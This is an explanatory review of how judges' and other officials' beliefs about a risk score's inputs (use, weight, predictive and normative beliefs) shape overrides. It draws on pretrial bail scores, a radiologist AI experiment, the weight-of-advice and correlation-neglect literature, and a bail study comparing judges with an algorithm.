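# How beliefs about a risk model's inputs affect whether decision-makers follow or override its scores

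## Risk scores, their inputs, and how following or overriding is measured

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a bad outcome is for one person or case. Judges receive risk scores when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, lenders when deciding on a loan, and child welfare screeners when deciding whether a report of neglect needs an investigation. The model computes the score from inputs (also called features), which are recorded facts about the case, such as age or prior arrests. The official usually makes the final decision and may override the score, meaning depart from it. Some researchers see overrides mostly as mistakes. Others see them as corrections for what the model leaves out, or as moral judgements about what should count. Still others attribute them to causes that have little to do with inputs. Much of this disagreement depends on what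 officials believe about the inputs.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which US courts use before trial, is a typical example. It adds up points. The tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) cover nine factors and three outcomes: missing a court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offence. For the new-arrest score, being 22 or younger adds 2 points, a pending charge adds 3, and a single missed court date in the past two years adds 1. The total can reach 13 and converts to a scale from 1 to 6. A 22-year-old with a pending charge and one recent missed date has 6 points and a scaled score of 4. At 23, the same defendant would have 4 points and a scaled score of 3.

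An input's weight is the number of points attached to it. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), the PSA's weights came from a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how much each input changes the odds of a yes-or-no outcome while the other inputs stay the same. The developers then rounded the results, partly to make scoring easier. Most criminal justice scores are about this simple. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk assessment in the courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) could identify only one deployed system that uses more advanced machine learning, the Pennsylvania parole board's.

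To turn a score into a recommendation, somebody has to choose a cutoff, such as "release below this score, detain at or above it". A lower cutoff flags more of the people who would go on to offend, but also more of those who would not, so Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice normative rather than empirical. Each local court system that uses the PSA writes its own table matching scores to release conditions, and according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *How the PSA Works*, the judge still makes the decision. A judge can therefore override a recommendation without disputing the score. She may accept that a defendant's risk is 36 percent and think that 36 percent is too low to jail anyone.

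### An invented score

Real instruments have too many inputs for easy arithmetic, so the examples from here on use an invented pretrial score with two inputs. Every defendant starts with 20 points. Each missed court date adds 4, and being under 23 adds 15. Each point represents one percentage point of risk, and a score of 35 or more comes with a recommendation to detain.

A 30-year-old with three missed court dates has a score of 32, and the recommendation is release. A fourth missed date raises the score to 36, and the recommendation changes to detention. A 22-year-old who has never missed a date has a score of 35, which is also high enough for a detention recommendation. With three missed dates, the 22-year-old's score is 47.

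### Four kinds of belief about an input

A judge who looks at the 22-year-old's score can hold four different kinds of belief about age or missed court dates:

- A use belief is about whether the model takes an input into account. A judge who thinks that the score ignores missed court dates has a false use belief.
- A weight belief is about how strongly an input moves the score. A judge may know that age counts and guess that being under 23 adds 5 points, when it adds 15.
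- A predictive belief is about how strongly an input is related to the outcome in fact. A judge may know about the 15 points and think that young defendants are really only 5 percentage points riskier than older ones with the same record.
- A normative belief is about whether an input ought to count, whatever it predicts. A judge may grant that the 15 points are accurate and still think it wrong to jail someone for being 22.

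These beliefs should be kept separate because different evidence bears on each. The points table settles beliefs about which inputs a score uses and how much weight they get. Testing beliefs about whether an input is predictive requires data on what defendants went on to do. Those data are incomplete because a court never learns what the people it detained would have done if released. Neither the table nor outcome data can settle a normative belief about whether an input should be used, although researchers have surveyed people about which inputs they think are fair.

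A judge can hold mistaken use beliefs about the PSA because its scores don't all use the same inputs. Age counts towards the new-arrest score but not the score for missing court, so a judge who has learned that "the PSA uses age" will be wrong about the second score.

Any of the four beliefs can lead to the same override. Suppose a judge releases the 22-year-old with a score of 35. She may have thought that the model left out the clean attendance record, that it added more for age than it does, that youth is less predictive than its weight in the model implies, or that youth shouldn't count. In each case the score looks too high to her, and the court file records only the release, not her reason.

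Some overrides also have causes other than the model's inputs. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's description, the model's prediction depends only on recorded facts, while a judge's prediction also depends on private information (facts the model lacks, such as an expression of remorse) and on noise such as fatigue or a defendant's demeanour.

### Measuring reliance

Reliance is how far a person's final estimate or decision follows the score. The crudest measure is the override rate, the share of cases in which the decision departs from the recommendation. Researchers can compute it from ordinary records that contain both the recommendation and the decision. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that in the first randomised field trial of a risk score, judges who received PSA recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, an override rate of 30 percent.

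Judges did not necessarily rely on the score in all of the 70 percent of decisions that matched it. A judge who would have released the defendant anyway has not relied on a recommendation to release. The trial also included control cases in which judges did not see the PSA, and the rates of false positives and false negatives did not differ significantly between the two groups. We would expect roughly this result if many of the judges who agreed with the PSA would have made the same decisions without it, though similar error rates don't prove that they would have.

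To separate reliance from agreement, experimenters ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice. Psychologists call this set-up a judge-advisor system (the "judge" is whoever decides, in court or not). Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people deciding with AI advice, 20 of which used some version of this set-up. Experimenters can compare the two answers to compute how often people switch, meaning they change their first decision after seeing the advice.

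Switching rates depend heavily on which cases are in the denominator. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases after seeing algorithmic advice. That figure counts all cases, including any where participants already agreed with the advice and had nothing to switch to. If they had agreed from the start in 80 percent of cases, they would have switched in about a third of their disagreements. If they had agreed in only half, they would have switched in about one in seven. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by defining reliance as the probability that a person ends up with the AI's recommendation, given that their own first answer was different. It leaves reliance undefined where the two answers are the same.

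Switching is still all or nothing. Someone who moves from 10 percent to 34 percent after seeing a high score hasn't switched if the cutoff is 35. When people give numerical estimates, researchers can use a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (score − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates a defendant's risk at 30, then sees a score of 50 and settles on 38. (The 50 comes from another model with the same cutoff, because the invented score can never be exactly 50.) She has moved 8 of the 20 points between her estimate and the score, so the weight of advice is 8/20, or 0.4. The weight is 0 if she ignores the score and 1 if she adopts it.

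A weight of 0.4 is fairly typical. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey and colleagues, 2023) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants. On average, people moved 32 percent of the way towards advice when the description of its source suggested low quality, 37 percent when the description was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. The weight may be somewhat higher for professionals using a risk score. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice in pathology, cites a mean of about 0.54 among general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI support.

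The weight can also be read as a measure of trust. If a person averages her own estimate and the advice, weighting each by how precise she thinks it is, then a weight of *w* on the advice implies that she considers it *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as her own estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) sets out. For the judge above, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, so she acted as if the score were two thirds as precise as her first guess. This reading assumes that she was averaging. If she instead started from the score of 50 and subtracted 12 points because she thought it overcounted youth, the weight would still be 0.4, but reading it as a measure of trust would be wrong.

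The formula is also undefined when the first estimate equals the score, and unstable when the two are close. A judge who starts at 49, sees a score of 50 and ends at 52 has a weight of advice of 3. Experimenters commonly trim such values to the range between 0 and 1, which keeps the averages sensible but hides the cases in which people moved past the score or away from it. Himmelstein (2022) found in several datasets that responses cluster into three groups, in which people decline the advice, adopt it fully or compromise somewhere in between. Averages can therefore mislead, since a mean of 0.4 could describe a group in which everyone moved two fifths of the way to the score, or one in which two fifths of the people adopted it and the rest ignored it. Himmelstein also found that people discounted advice that was very close to their own estimate or very far from it, which suggests that the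 weight varies from case to case even for one person and one source.

The three measures can give different results for the same case. The table shows three judges deciding the case of the defendant with a score of 50, for whom the recommendation is detention. Each judge applies the cutoff of 35 to their own estimate.

| | First estimate | Final estimate | Decision | Override? | Switch? | Weight of advice |
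|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 30 | 38 | Detain | No | Yes | 0.4 |
| Judge B | 36 | 36 | Detain | No | No | 0 |
| Judge C | 10 | 34 | Release | Yes | No | 0.6 |

Judge B counts as having followed the recommendation despite ignoring the score, while Judge C counts as an override despite moving further towards the score than anyone else. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2018) added a weight-of-advice experiment to *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* for a related reason. A final answer close to the model's can follow from a large revision or from almost none, and researchers need the first estimate to distinguish the two. Outside the laboratory, officials rarely write down a first estimate before they see the score, so field studies rely mostly on override rates, and most of the evidence on switching and weight of advice comes from experiments.

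None of these measures shows whether following the score was a good idea. Guo and colleagues split the loss from poor reliance into two parts. One is the loss from following the advice too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss (the term does not refer to race or sex), is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. For example, two judges may each override 30 percent of recommendations, but one may override where the model is weakest while the other overrides more or less at random. Beliefs about inputs matter especially for discrimination loss because they affect which cases a person overrides.

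### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Much of the best-known research on following scores is about people's attitudes to algorithms in general. In the five studies in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had seen the model perform, and therefore err, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform the human.

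By contrast, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people revising estimates relied more on advice when they were told it came from an algorithm. Participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then all received the same advice, 163 pounds. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when they were told the number came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people.

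The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg and colleagues note that other researchers often cite the 2015 paper as proof that people generally dislike algorithms, although it is about the effect of seeing an algorithm err. Participants in the 2015 paper's control conditions, who hadn't seen the model or the human perform, chose the model more often than the human. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) also describes both attitudes as dependent on context.

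Both, though, are too coarse to explain individual overrides well. In the first of the 2015 studies, participants made a single choice between the model and their own judgement for all ten forecasts, so the study could not show why someone might accept the model's forecast for one applicant and reject it for the next. An attitude to algorithms can help explain why one judge overrides more often than another, or why a judge overrides more after a visible error. It explains much less about why the same judge, on the same morning, detains a 30-year-old whose four missed court dates bring the score to 36 and releases a 22-year-old whose age alone brings it to 35. Both scores come from the same model and differ mainly in which input supplied the points.

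## How a belief about an input makes a score look too high or too low

Suppose a judge estimates each defendant's risk before she sees the invented pretrial score. She agrees that each missed court date deserves 4 points but thinks that being under 23 deserves 5 points, not the model's 15. She also accepts that the model's average score is right. In her court, 30 percent of defendants are under 23.

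If she only cut the points for youth, her average estimate would fall by 3, because 30 percent of defendants would each lose 10 points. To keep the average where it was, she has to start everyone at 23 points instead of 20. Her own score is therefore 23 points, plus 4 for each missed date, plus 5 if the defendant is under 23 years old.

Now take two defendants who have each missed one court date. The 20-year-old has a score of 39, and her estimate is 32, so the score looks 7 points too high to her. The 40-year-old has a score of 24, and her estimate is 27, so that score looks 3 points too low. The same thing happens with any score that adds up points:

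her estimate − score = the sum over inputs of (her weight − model's weight) × (case's value − average value)

For youth, her weight minus the model's weight is −10. The input is 1 for defendants under 23 and 0 for everyone else, and its average is 0.3. The 20-year-old's score therefore looks 7 points too high to her, because −10 × (1 − 0.3) = −7, and the 40-year-old's looks 3 points too low, because −10 × (0 − 0.3) = +3. Missed dates don't affect these differences because she and the model weight them equally. If she didn't adjust the starting points, every young defendant's score would look 10 points too high and everyone else's would look right. The formula and numbers don't come from a published study. They illustrate what follows if a person accepts the average score but would weight the inputs differently.

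Disagreements about two inputs can also cancel out. Suppose the average defendant has missed 0.5 dates, and she thinks each missed date deserves 6 points. For a 20-year-old with four missed dates, the disagreement about youth is still −7, while the disagreement about missed dates is 2 × 3.5 = +7. The score of 51 looks exactly right to her, although she disputes both weights. So a judge can accept a score without agreeing with how the model reached it.

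### When the disagreement changes the decision

If the judge who disagrees only about youth has a weight of advice of 0.6, she moves 60 percent of the way from her own estimate of 32 for the 20-year-old to the model's score of 39, and ends at 36.2. That is above the cutoff of 35, so she detains him, even though she would have released him based on her own estimate. With the model's score, she would release him only if her weight of advice were below 3/7, or about 0.43. That threshold is within the range of averages that Bailey and colleagues found, so a fairly ordinary difference in how much people trust a model could decide this case.

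To the judge, the score looks 7 points too high for every defendant under 23, but this affects her decision only near the cutoff. A 20-year-old with two missed dates scores 43, and the judge's own estimate is 36, so she detains him whatever her weight of advice. A 20-year-old with no missed dates scores 35, and her estimate is 28, so she releases him unless she adopts the score completely.

Older defendants' scores look too low to her, but this hardly ever changes a decision. A 40-year-old with three missed dates has a score of 32. Her own estimate is 35, which would mean detention, but any weight at all on the score brings her final figure back under the cutoff. At a weight of advice of 0.4, she would release some young defendants against the recommendation and never detain an older one against it. The court's records would then show leniency to the young and no severity to the old, even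 though her forecasts differ from the model's in both directions. (This assumes that she gives the score the same weight in every case, which real people often don't.)

A belief about an input can also lead people to give less weight to all of a model's advice. In *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction* (2026), a small qualitative study of people using a diabetes risk calculator, one participant noticed that smoking had no effect on the predicted risk and said that this "makes me less confident". Someone who reacts this way may discount the calculator's predictions for everyone, including people who have never smoked. To an observer, this would look like a general aversion to algorithms, even though it began with a belief about one input.

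### Telling the four kinds of belief apart

The judge who would give youth 5 points has a predictive belief that changes her forecast. A false weight belief can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose another judge correctly thinks youth is worth 15 points but believes the model adds 25. If she starts from the score and corrects for this imagined excess, she will take 7 points off the 20-year-old's score and add 3 to the 40-year-old's. Analyzing the two judges' estimates could not distinguish them, but showing them both the points table could. The judge with the false weight belief would then have nothing left to correct, while the other would still think 15 points is too many.

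A judge with a normative belief may agree with the model's forecasts. How she treats older defendants depends on her objection. If she thinks age shouldn't count at all, she should also remove the advantage it gives older defendants. If she keeps the average fixed, she would treat both defendants with one missed date as having 28.5 points. But if she thinks youth calls for mercy, she can be lenient to the young without being harsher to the old.

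A false use belief produces a different pattern. A judge who thinks the score ignores missed dates will add 4 points for each one in the file, so her corrections will depend on the attendance record and not on age. The table shows the forecast each judge would make for the two defendants if she acted fully on her belief.

| Belief | 20-year-old (score 39) | 40-year-old (score 24) | After she sees the points table |
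|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive: youth is worth only 5 points | 32 | 27 | No change |
| Weight: the model adds 25 points for youth and should add 15 | 32 | 27 | 39 and 24 |
| Use: the model ignores missed dates | 43 | 28 | 39 and 24 |
| Normative: youth calls for mercy | 39 | 24 | No change, and she may still release the 20-year-old |

Researchers therefore need forecasts as well as decisions to distinguish a normative belief from a predictive one. If they look only at decisions, a cutoff can make a purely predictive belief about youth look like one-sided mercy. Forecasts can mislead too, because a judge who has already decided to release someone may lower her forecast to match.

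### Double counting

The judge who adds points for missed dates counts them twice, because the score already includes them. If a 30-year-old with two missed dates has a score of 28, the judge adds 8 points, reaches 36 and detains someone whose score is well below the cutoff. Adding 8 points would be too much even if the model did ignore missed dates. The score would then describe a defendant with an average number of them, so she should add points only for any missed dates above that average.

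Researchers on business forecasting have long known about this problem, because managers often adjust a computer's sales forecasts by hand. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment by Lim and O'Connor (1996) in which participants forecast soft-drink sales at Bondi Beach using a statistical forecast, temperature data or both. Raising a forecast for a hot day makes sense if the model uses only past sales. If the model already includes temperature, the same adjustment counts the heat twice, which the 2024 paper calls "double counting bias". *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, also lists double counting among the reasons manual adjustments can make forecasts worse. Whether the adjustment helps depends on whether the forecaster is right about which inputs the model uses.

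A judge who never reads the points table might still hope to learn the inputs by watching which defendants get high scores. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested how well people learn this way from social media feeds. They assigned 1,250 participants to 25 ranking algorithms, about 50 to each. Participants viewed political posts in their algorithm's order, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy.

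Participants were right 85 percent of the time when the algorithm met three conditions: people readily noticed the concept behind it, the concept was a single coherent idea, and people applied it in much the same way as the algorithm. Ranking by number of likes and ranking by severe toxicity both met all three. When an algorithm failed at least one condition, average accuracy was 54 percent. For example, few people noticed that an algorithm was ranking posts by their share of commas, and few could work out a formula that took likes, subtracted twenty times the retweets and divided by views. Technical complexity mattered little, since people predicted the toxicity ranking well even though it used a deep learning model, and few recognized the comma ranking even though commas are easy for a computer to count.

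Some participants predicted well but were wrong about which inputs the algorithm used. Many of those whose algorithm ranked only by likes thought it also used retweets, replies or views, which tend to rise and fall with likes. A judge could make a similar mistake. Defendants who have missed many court dates probably also tend to have more arrests, so she could guess correctly who will get a high score and still be wrong about which input raises it. She might also think of most of the PSA's inputs as "criminal record" and overlook age. However, Popowski and colleagues didn't study risk scores, and their participants had only a short session and no description of the algorithm. Their results apply best to officials who see scores but not the rules behind them.

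### Correlation neglect

People can count the same evidence twice even when they know exactly which inputs a model uses. Suppose a judge sees three missed court dates in a defendant's file and becomes worried. She then takes a high score as confirmation and becomes more worried, even though the score is high partly because of the same missed dates. Economists call this correlation neglect, which means treating two pieces of evidence as independent when they partly rest on the same facts.

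*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example that shows how much independence matters. A disease affects 0.1 percent of people. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. Based on a flag from either one alone, a patient's chance of disease is about 6.5 percent. If both flag the patient using different evidence, the chance is 83.1 percent. If the AI instead read the same X-ray as the doctor in the same way, its flag would add nothing and the chance would still be about 6.5 percent, but a doctor who neglected the overlap would put it at 83.1 percent.

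In their general model, the world contains a large number of small cues about the truth. The person sees some of the cues and the AI sees some. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The precision of each source is the inverse of its variance, so a more informative source has a higher precision. The person correctly judges how good each source is, and her only mistake is to treat them as independent. Her expected squared error is then

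1/*T* + 2λ*τ*/*T*²

where *τ* is the AI's precision and *T* is the sum of the AI's precision, the person's precision and the precision of what she knew at the outset. The 1/*T* is the error she would have if the sources really were independent, and the rest is a penalty for overlap.

If the overlap is below one half, seeing the AI's output reduces her error, however weak the AI is. Above one half, seeing a weak AI's output increases her error. The table shows expected squared errors calculated from their formulas for an overlap of two thirds, with the person's precision and the precision of her initial knowledge both set to 1.

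| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who ignores the overlap | Person who allows for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.507 | 0.483 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 |
| 1.2 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

With the weakest AI, the person who ignores the overlap does worse than she would alone, which Amin and colleagues call impairment. With an AI as good as she is, she does better than either of them alone (complementarity). With an AI somewhat better than she is, it would be best to leave her out (automation). If the overlap were above three quarters, she couldn't achieve complementarity with an AI of any strength. A person who allows for the overlap has the lowest error in every row, so the extra information is harmful only when the person ignores the overlap.

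For a risk score, the overlap in information is smaller than the overlap in inputs, and nobody can work out its size from a points table. A court file typically contains every fact the model uses, so the overlap in inputs is typically close to 1. But the model's weights also reflect the outcomes of many past cases, most of which the judge hasn't seen. She can therefore still learn from the score how much the facts she already knows matter.

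Distrust can offset some of the double counting. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, models distrust and double counting separately for yes-or-no decisions. If someone ignores the overlap but gives the AI's evidence its full weight, a weak AI does harm once the overlap exceeds one half. If they give the evidence only a quarter of the weight it deserves, the threshold rises to about seven eighths. The team then estimated trust from the answers of 643 people who worked on multiple-choice questions with one of two AI systems, and found that people gave the AI's evidence 28.5 percent of the weight that an ideal reasoner would. But the overlap in these tasks was fairly small, so the study provides little evidence about whether people were neglecting it.

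### The radiologist experiment

Better evidence on correlation neglect comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026, first circulated in 2023). They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw the X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They gave their own probability for each disease and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Some radiologists assessed the same patients with and without the AI's probabilities, usually at least two weeks apart.

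Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists that the AI used only the X-ray, showed them fifty examples of its output and required them to pass a comprehension test. So the radiologists had no reason to think that the AI used information about the patient that wasn't in the image.

No medical test could settle every case, so the researchers compared each answer with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its predictions, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's fell by 18.3 percent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their average error by 4 percent.

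The average hides gains and losses that roughly cancel out. The AI's predictions helped when they were close to zero, meaning that the system was confident that a disease was absent. They did harm when they were in the middle of the range. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average for having seen them, so Agarwal and colleagues estimated what the radiologists were doing instead. They worked with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a disease is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

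final log-odds = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × (log-odds of her own estimate)

For an ideal reasoner, *b* and *d* are both 1, and the AI's evidence includes only what it adds to her own reading. In the version that fitted best, *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, which means the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also double counted the X-ray, because they treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading.

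Together, these two mistakes can move a radiologist's estimate away from the AI's. Suppose that 10 percent of patients have a disease, and a radiologist puts one patient's chance at 50 percent while the AI puts it at 30 percent. If she treats the AI as independent, its figure is evidence of disease, because it's three times the usual rate. With the estimated weights, her estimate rises to about 59 percent. But if both figures come from the same image, the AI's is more like a second reading that found disease less likely, and it should usually lower her estimate. Her weight of advice is negative here, and after trimming she would appear to have ignored the AI.

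The 10, 30 and 50 percent figures are invented, but the radiologists' average answers show the same pattern. When the AI gave a probability between 20 and 60 percent, their estimates rose, whereas an ideal reasoner's would have fallen. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that in 22.5 percent of assessments, treating the AI as independent would move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Seeing the AI's prediction increased the error by 0.042 in those assessments and reduced it by 0.095 in the 25.1 percent where the same assumption would move her estimate in the right direction without overshooting. The average error across the whole experiment was 0.22.

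When the AI was confident that a disease was absent, radiologists lowered their estimates and became more accurate. This doesn't fit another possible explanation, that radiologists raise their estimates readily but are reluctant to lower them, perhaps because they fear being sued over a missed disease. But the case for correlation neglect still depends on a statistical model that the researchers had not registered in advance, and on expert opinion as the measure of truth. The researchers also take no position on why radiologists behaved as if the evidence were independent. The radiologists may have misunderstood how the AI's predictions related to their own, or they may have understood the overlap but failed to allow for it when they revised their estimates. Knowing that the AI used only the X-ray evidently didn't prevent the mistake.

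## The view that overrides based on beliefs about inputs mostly make decisions worse

The radiologists' results fit an old view in psychology that people who adjust a formula's predictions usually make them less accurate. On this view, a judge who thinks a risk score adds too many points for youth should normally not let that opinion affect her decisions, even if she can argue for it well.

### Broken legs

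The view allows exceptions. The standard example comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90 percent chance of going to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. The broken leg is close to decisive and easy to verify, and the formula leaves it out because it is too rare to show up in the data.

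A judge using the invented pretrial score might come across something similar. Suppose a 30-year-old has a score of 36 because of four missed court dates, and hospital records show that all four fell during one long stay. The model counts the missed dates but has no access to the reason for them, so the judge has private information that justifies an override. If she instead overrides a score because the defendant "is only 22", she is acting on her opinion about how much age should count, since the model already has his age.

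People also tend to see broken legs where there are none. Suppose that 10 cases in every 1,000 contain a real one and a judge spots nine of them. If she also mistakenly sees a broken leg in 10 percent of the other 990 cases, she will wrongly override 99 scores, or 11 for every correct override. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

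### Why crude weights beat intuitive ones

Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that crude weights are usually good enough. His argument applies to models whose weights a judge might call crude, such as the Public Safety Assessment, whose developers rounded them. In one of his examples, graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, the admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of only 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the same students. Adding up grades, test scores and the quality of the student's college with equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. Random weights with the correct signs gave an average correlation of 0.39.

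This works because most comparisons between people don't depend on the exact weights. In the invented score, a 30-year-old with four missed dates ranks above a 30-year-old with none, however many points each missed date adds. The weights matter only when each person is riskier on a different input. For example, the model ranks a 22-year-old with no missed dates (35) above a 40-year-old with three (32), while the judge who would give youth 5 points ranks them the other way round (28 and 35).

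By the same reasoning, the judge's own weights would also do fairly well if she applied them consistently, but people don't. If a judge adds 5 points for youth in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, she agrees with the model on average but differs from it by 10 points for every young defendant. Dawes described a way to show the harm to accuracy from this inconsistency by fitting a formula to a person's past judgements and using it to make the predictions. The formula fitted to the Oregon committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.25 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the committee itself. Dawes concluded that experts are good at choosing which inputs matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them.

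Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) found much the same in bail decisions. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the study, a model trained to imitate the judges would have reduced crime more than the judges did. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk defendants when the charge was minor and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when it was serious. This looks like a mistaken predictive belief about one input, although the evidence comes from comparing judges' decisions with an algorithm the researchers built, not from judges overriding a score.

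### Bail decisions in one city

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who had a score to override. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest. The report also listed the inputs and some facts that the scores don't use, such as the defendant's address and details of the charge. A new-arrest score of 6 came with a recommendation to detain. The judges generally decided from this report, before a video hearing that usually lasted less than five minutes. They overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent of all recommendations.

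Some of those judges may simply have preferred a different cutoff. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's own release rate. If a judge released 84.5 percent of defendants, they compared her misconduct rate (missed court dates and new arrests among the people released) with the rate the algorithm would have had by releasing the 84.5 percent with the lowest scores. The two rates will be the same for a judge who ranks defendants as the model does, however strict or lenient she is. If she ranks them differently, the comparison shows whether her ranking is better or worse.

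Nobody can observe the imaginary court's misconduct rate, because the real judges detained some of the defendants with low scores. Leaving those defendants out could bias the result, because judges may have detained them for good reasons that the data don't include. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

Angelova and colleagues got around this problem by using the way the court assigned cases. Within a given shift and period, the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so every judge saw a similar mix of people. The researchers could therefore estimate the misconduct rate of the whole group by estimating what a judge who released everyone would have seen. For each cutoff, they took the defendants at or below it and plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people she released. They then drew a line through the points and extended it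 to a release rate of 100 percent. The estimated misconduct rate was 13.8 percent for the 84.5 percent of defendants with a recommendation to release, and 14.7 percent for all defendants.

At the same release rates, misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10 percent did better, and they report the same shares in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025. They also estimate that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random.

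The comparison with the algorithm is much more secure than the comparison with chance. The table shows how both estimates change when the researchers define misconduct differently or look only at younger defendants.

| | Judges worse than the algorithm | Judges worse than random release |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 90% | 69% |
| Missed court dates only | 76% | 20% |
| New arrests only | 89% | 84% |
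| New violent arrests only | 94% | 92% |
| Misconduct weighted by its cost to society | 91% | 80% |
| Defendants aged 25 or younger | 84% | 30% |

The result for random release depends heavily on the estimated misconduct rate of 14.7 percent for all defendants. The judges released 83 percent of defendants, and those released had a misconduct rate of 15.9 percent. Taken literally, these figures imply that the detained defendants would have had a rate of about 9 percent, so the judges were detaining safer people than they released. But the 14.7 percent estimate has a standard error of 1 point, and a 1-point change in it would change the 9 percent by about 6 points.

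The 90 percent figure may also not apply to other courts or other scores. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations led to more errors than the decisions of judges working without it, mainly because they were too harsh. The city in Angelova and colleagues' study had developed its own score and tested it on local defendants, so its judges were compared with a better score.

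### What distinguished the better judges

To find out why some judges did better, Angelova and colleagues divided them into two groups. Judges who were at least 90 percent likely to be doing worse than the algorithm went into the low-skill group. Everyone else went into the high-skill group, so it includes more judges than the 10 percent who beat the algorithm. It handled about a fifth of the cases. On average, misconduct was 3.5 points higher than under the algorithm for the low-skill group and 1.5 points lower for the high-skill group. Luck doesn't seem to explain the difference, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second.

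High-skill and low-skill judges overrode the score about equally often and treated its inputs in nearly the same way. Among defendants with the same score, high-skill judges were about 13 percentage points less likely to release those who were already on probation or parole, and low-skill judges about 15 points less likely. The score already included probation or parole status, so the judges may have double counted it, or they may have thought it deserved more weight than the model gave it.

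To estimate how much harm this did, Angelova and colleagues fitted a model to each group's decisions using only the score's inputs, much as Dawes did with the admissions committee. If the low-skill judges had followed their own habits consistently, their misconduct rate would have been 0.7 points above the algorithm's, with a standard error of 0.6. The habits therefore account for about a fifth of the 3.5-point gap, and possibly none of it. Most of the harm in this court came from something other than a settled belief that one input deserves more weight than the model gives it, so the 90 percent figure doesn't prove that beliefs about inputs are harmful.

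Much of the rest seems to come from how judges used private information. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they were adding something useful, while the low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The low-skill judges were 9 points less likely to release defendants who had an out-of-state address, and the high-skill judges were 3 points less likely, although such an address was not especially predictive of misconduct. The low-skill judges were also more willing to release people with a violent charge involving an adult, which was predictive. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges reported giving more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and less to race.

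Low-skill judges also overreacted to salient events. Angelova and colleagues studied judges who had just heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, which provides almost no information about the next, unrelated defendant. Low-skill judges lowered their release rates by 5.6 points over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges hardly changed theirs, though the difference between the groups was not quite statistically significant. Across all judges, the drop was 9.4 points for defendants on probation or parole and 3.6 points for others.

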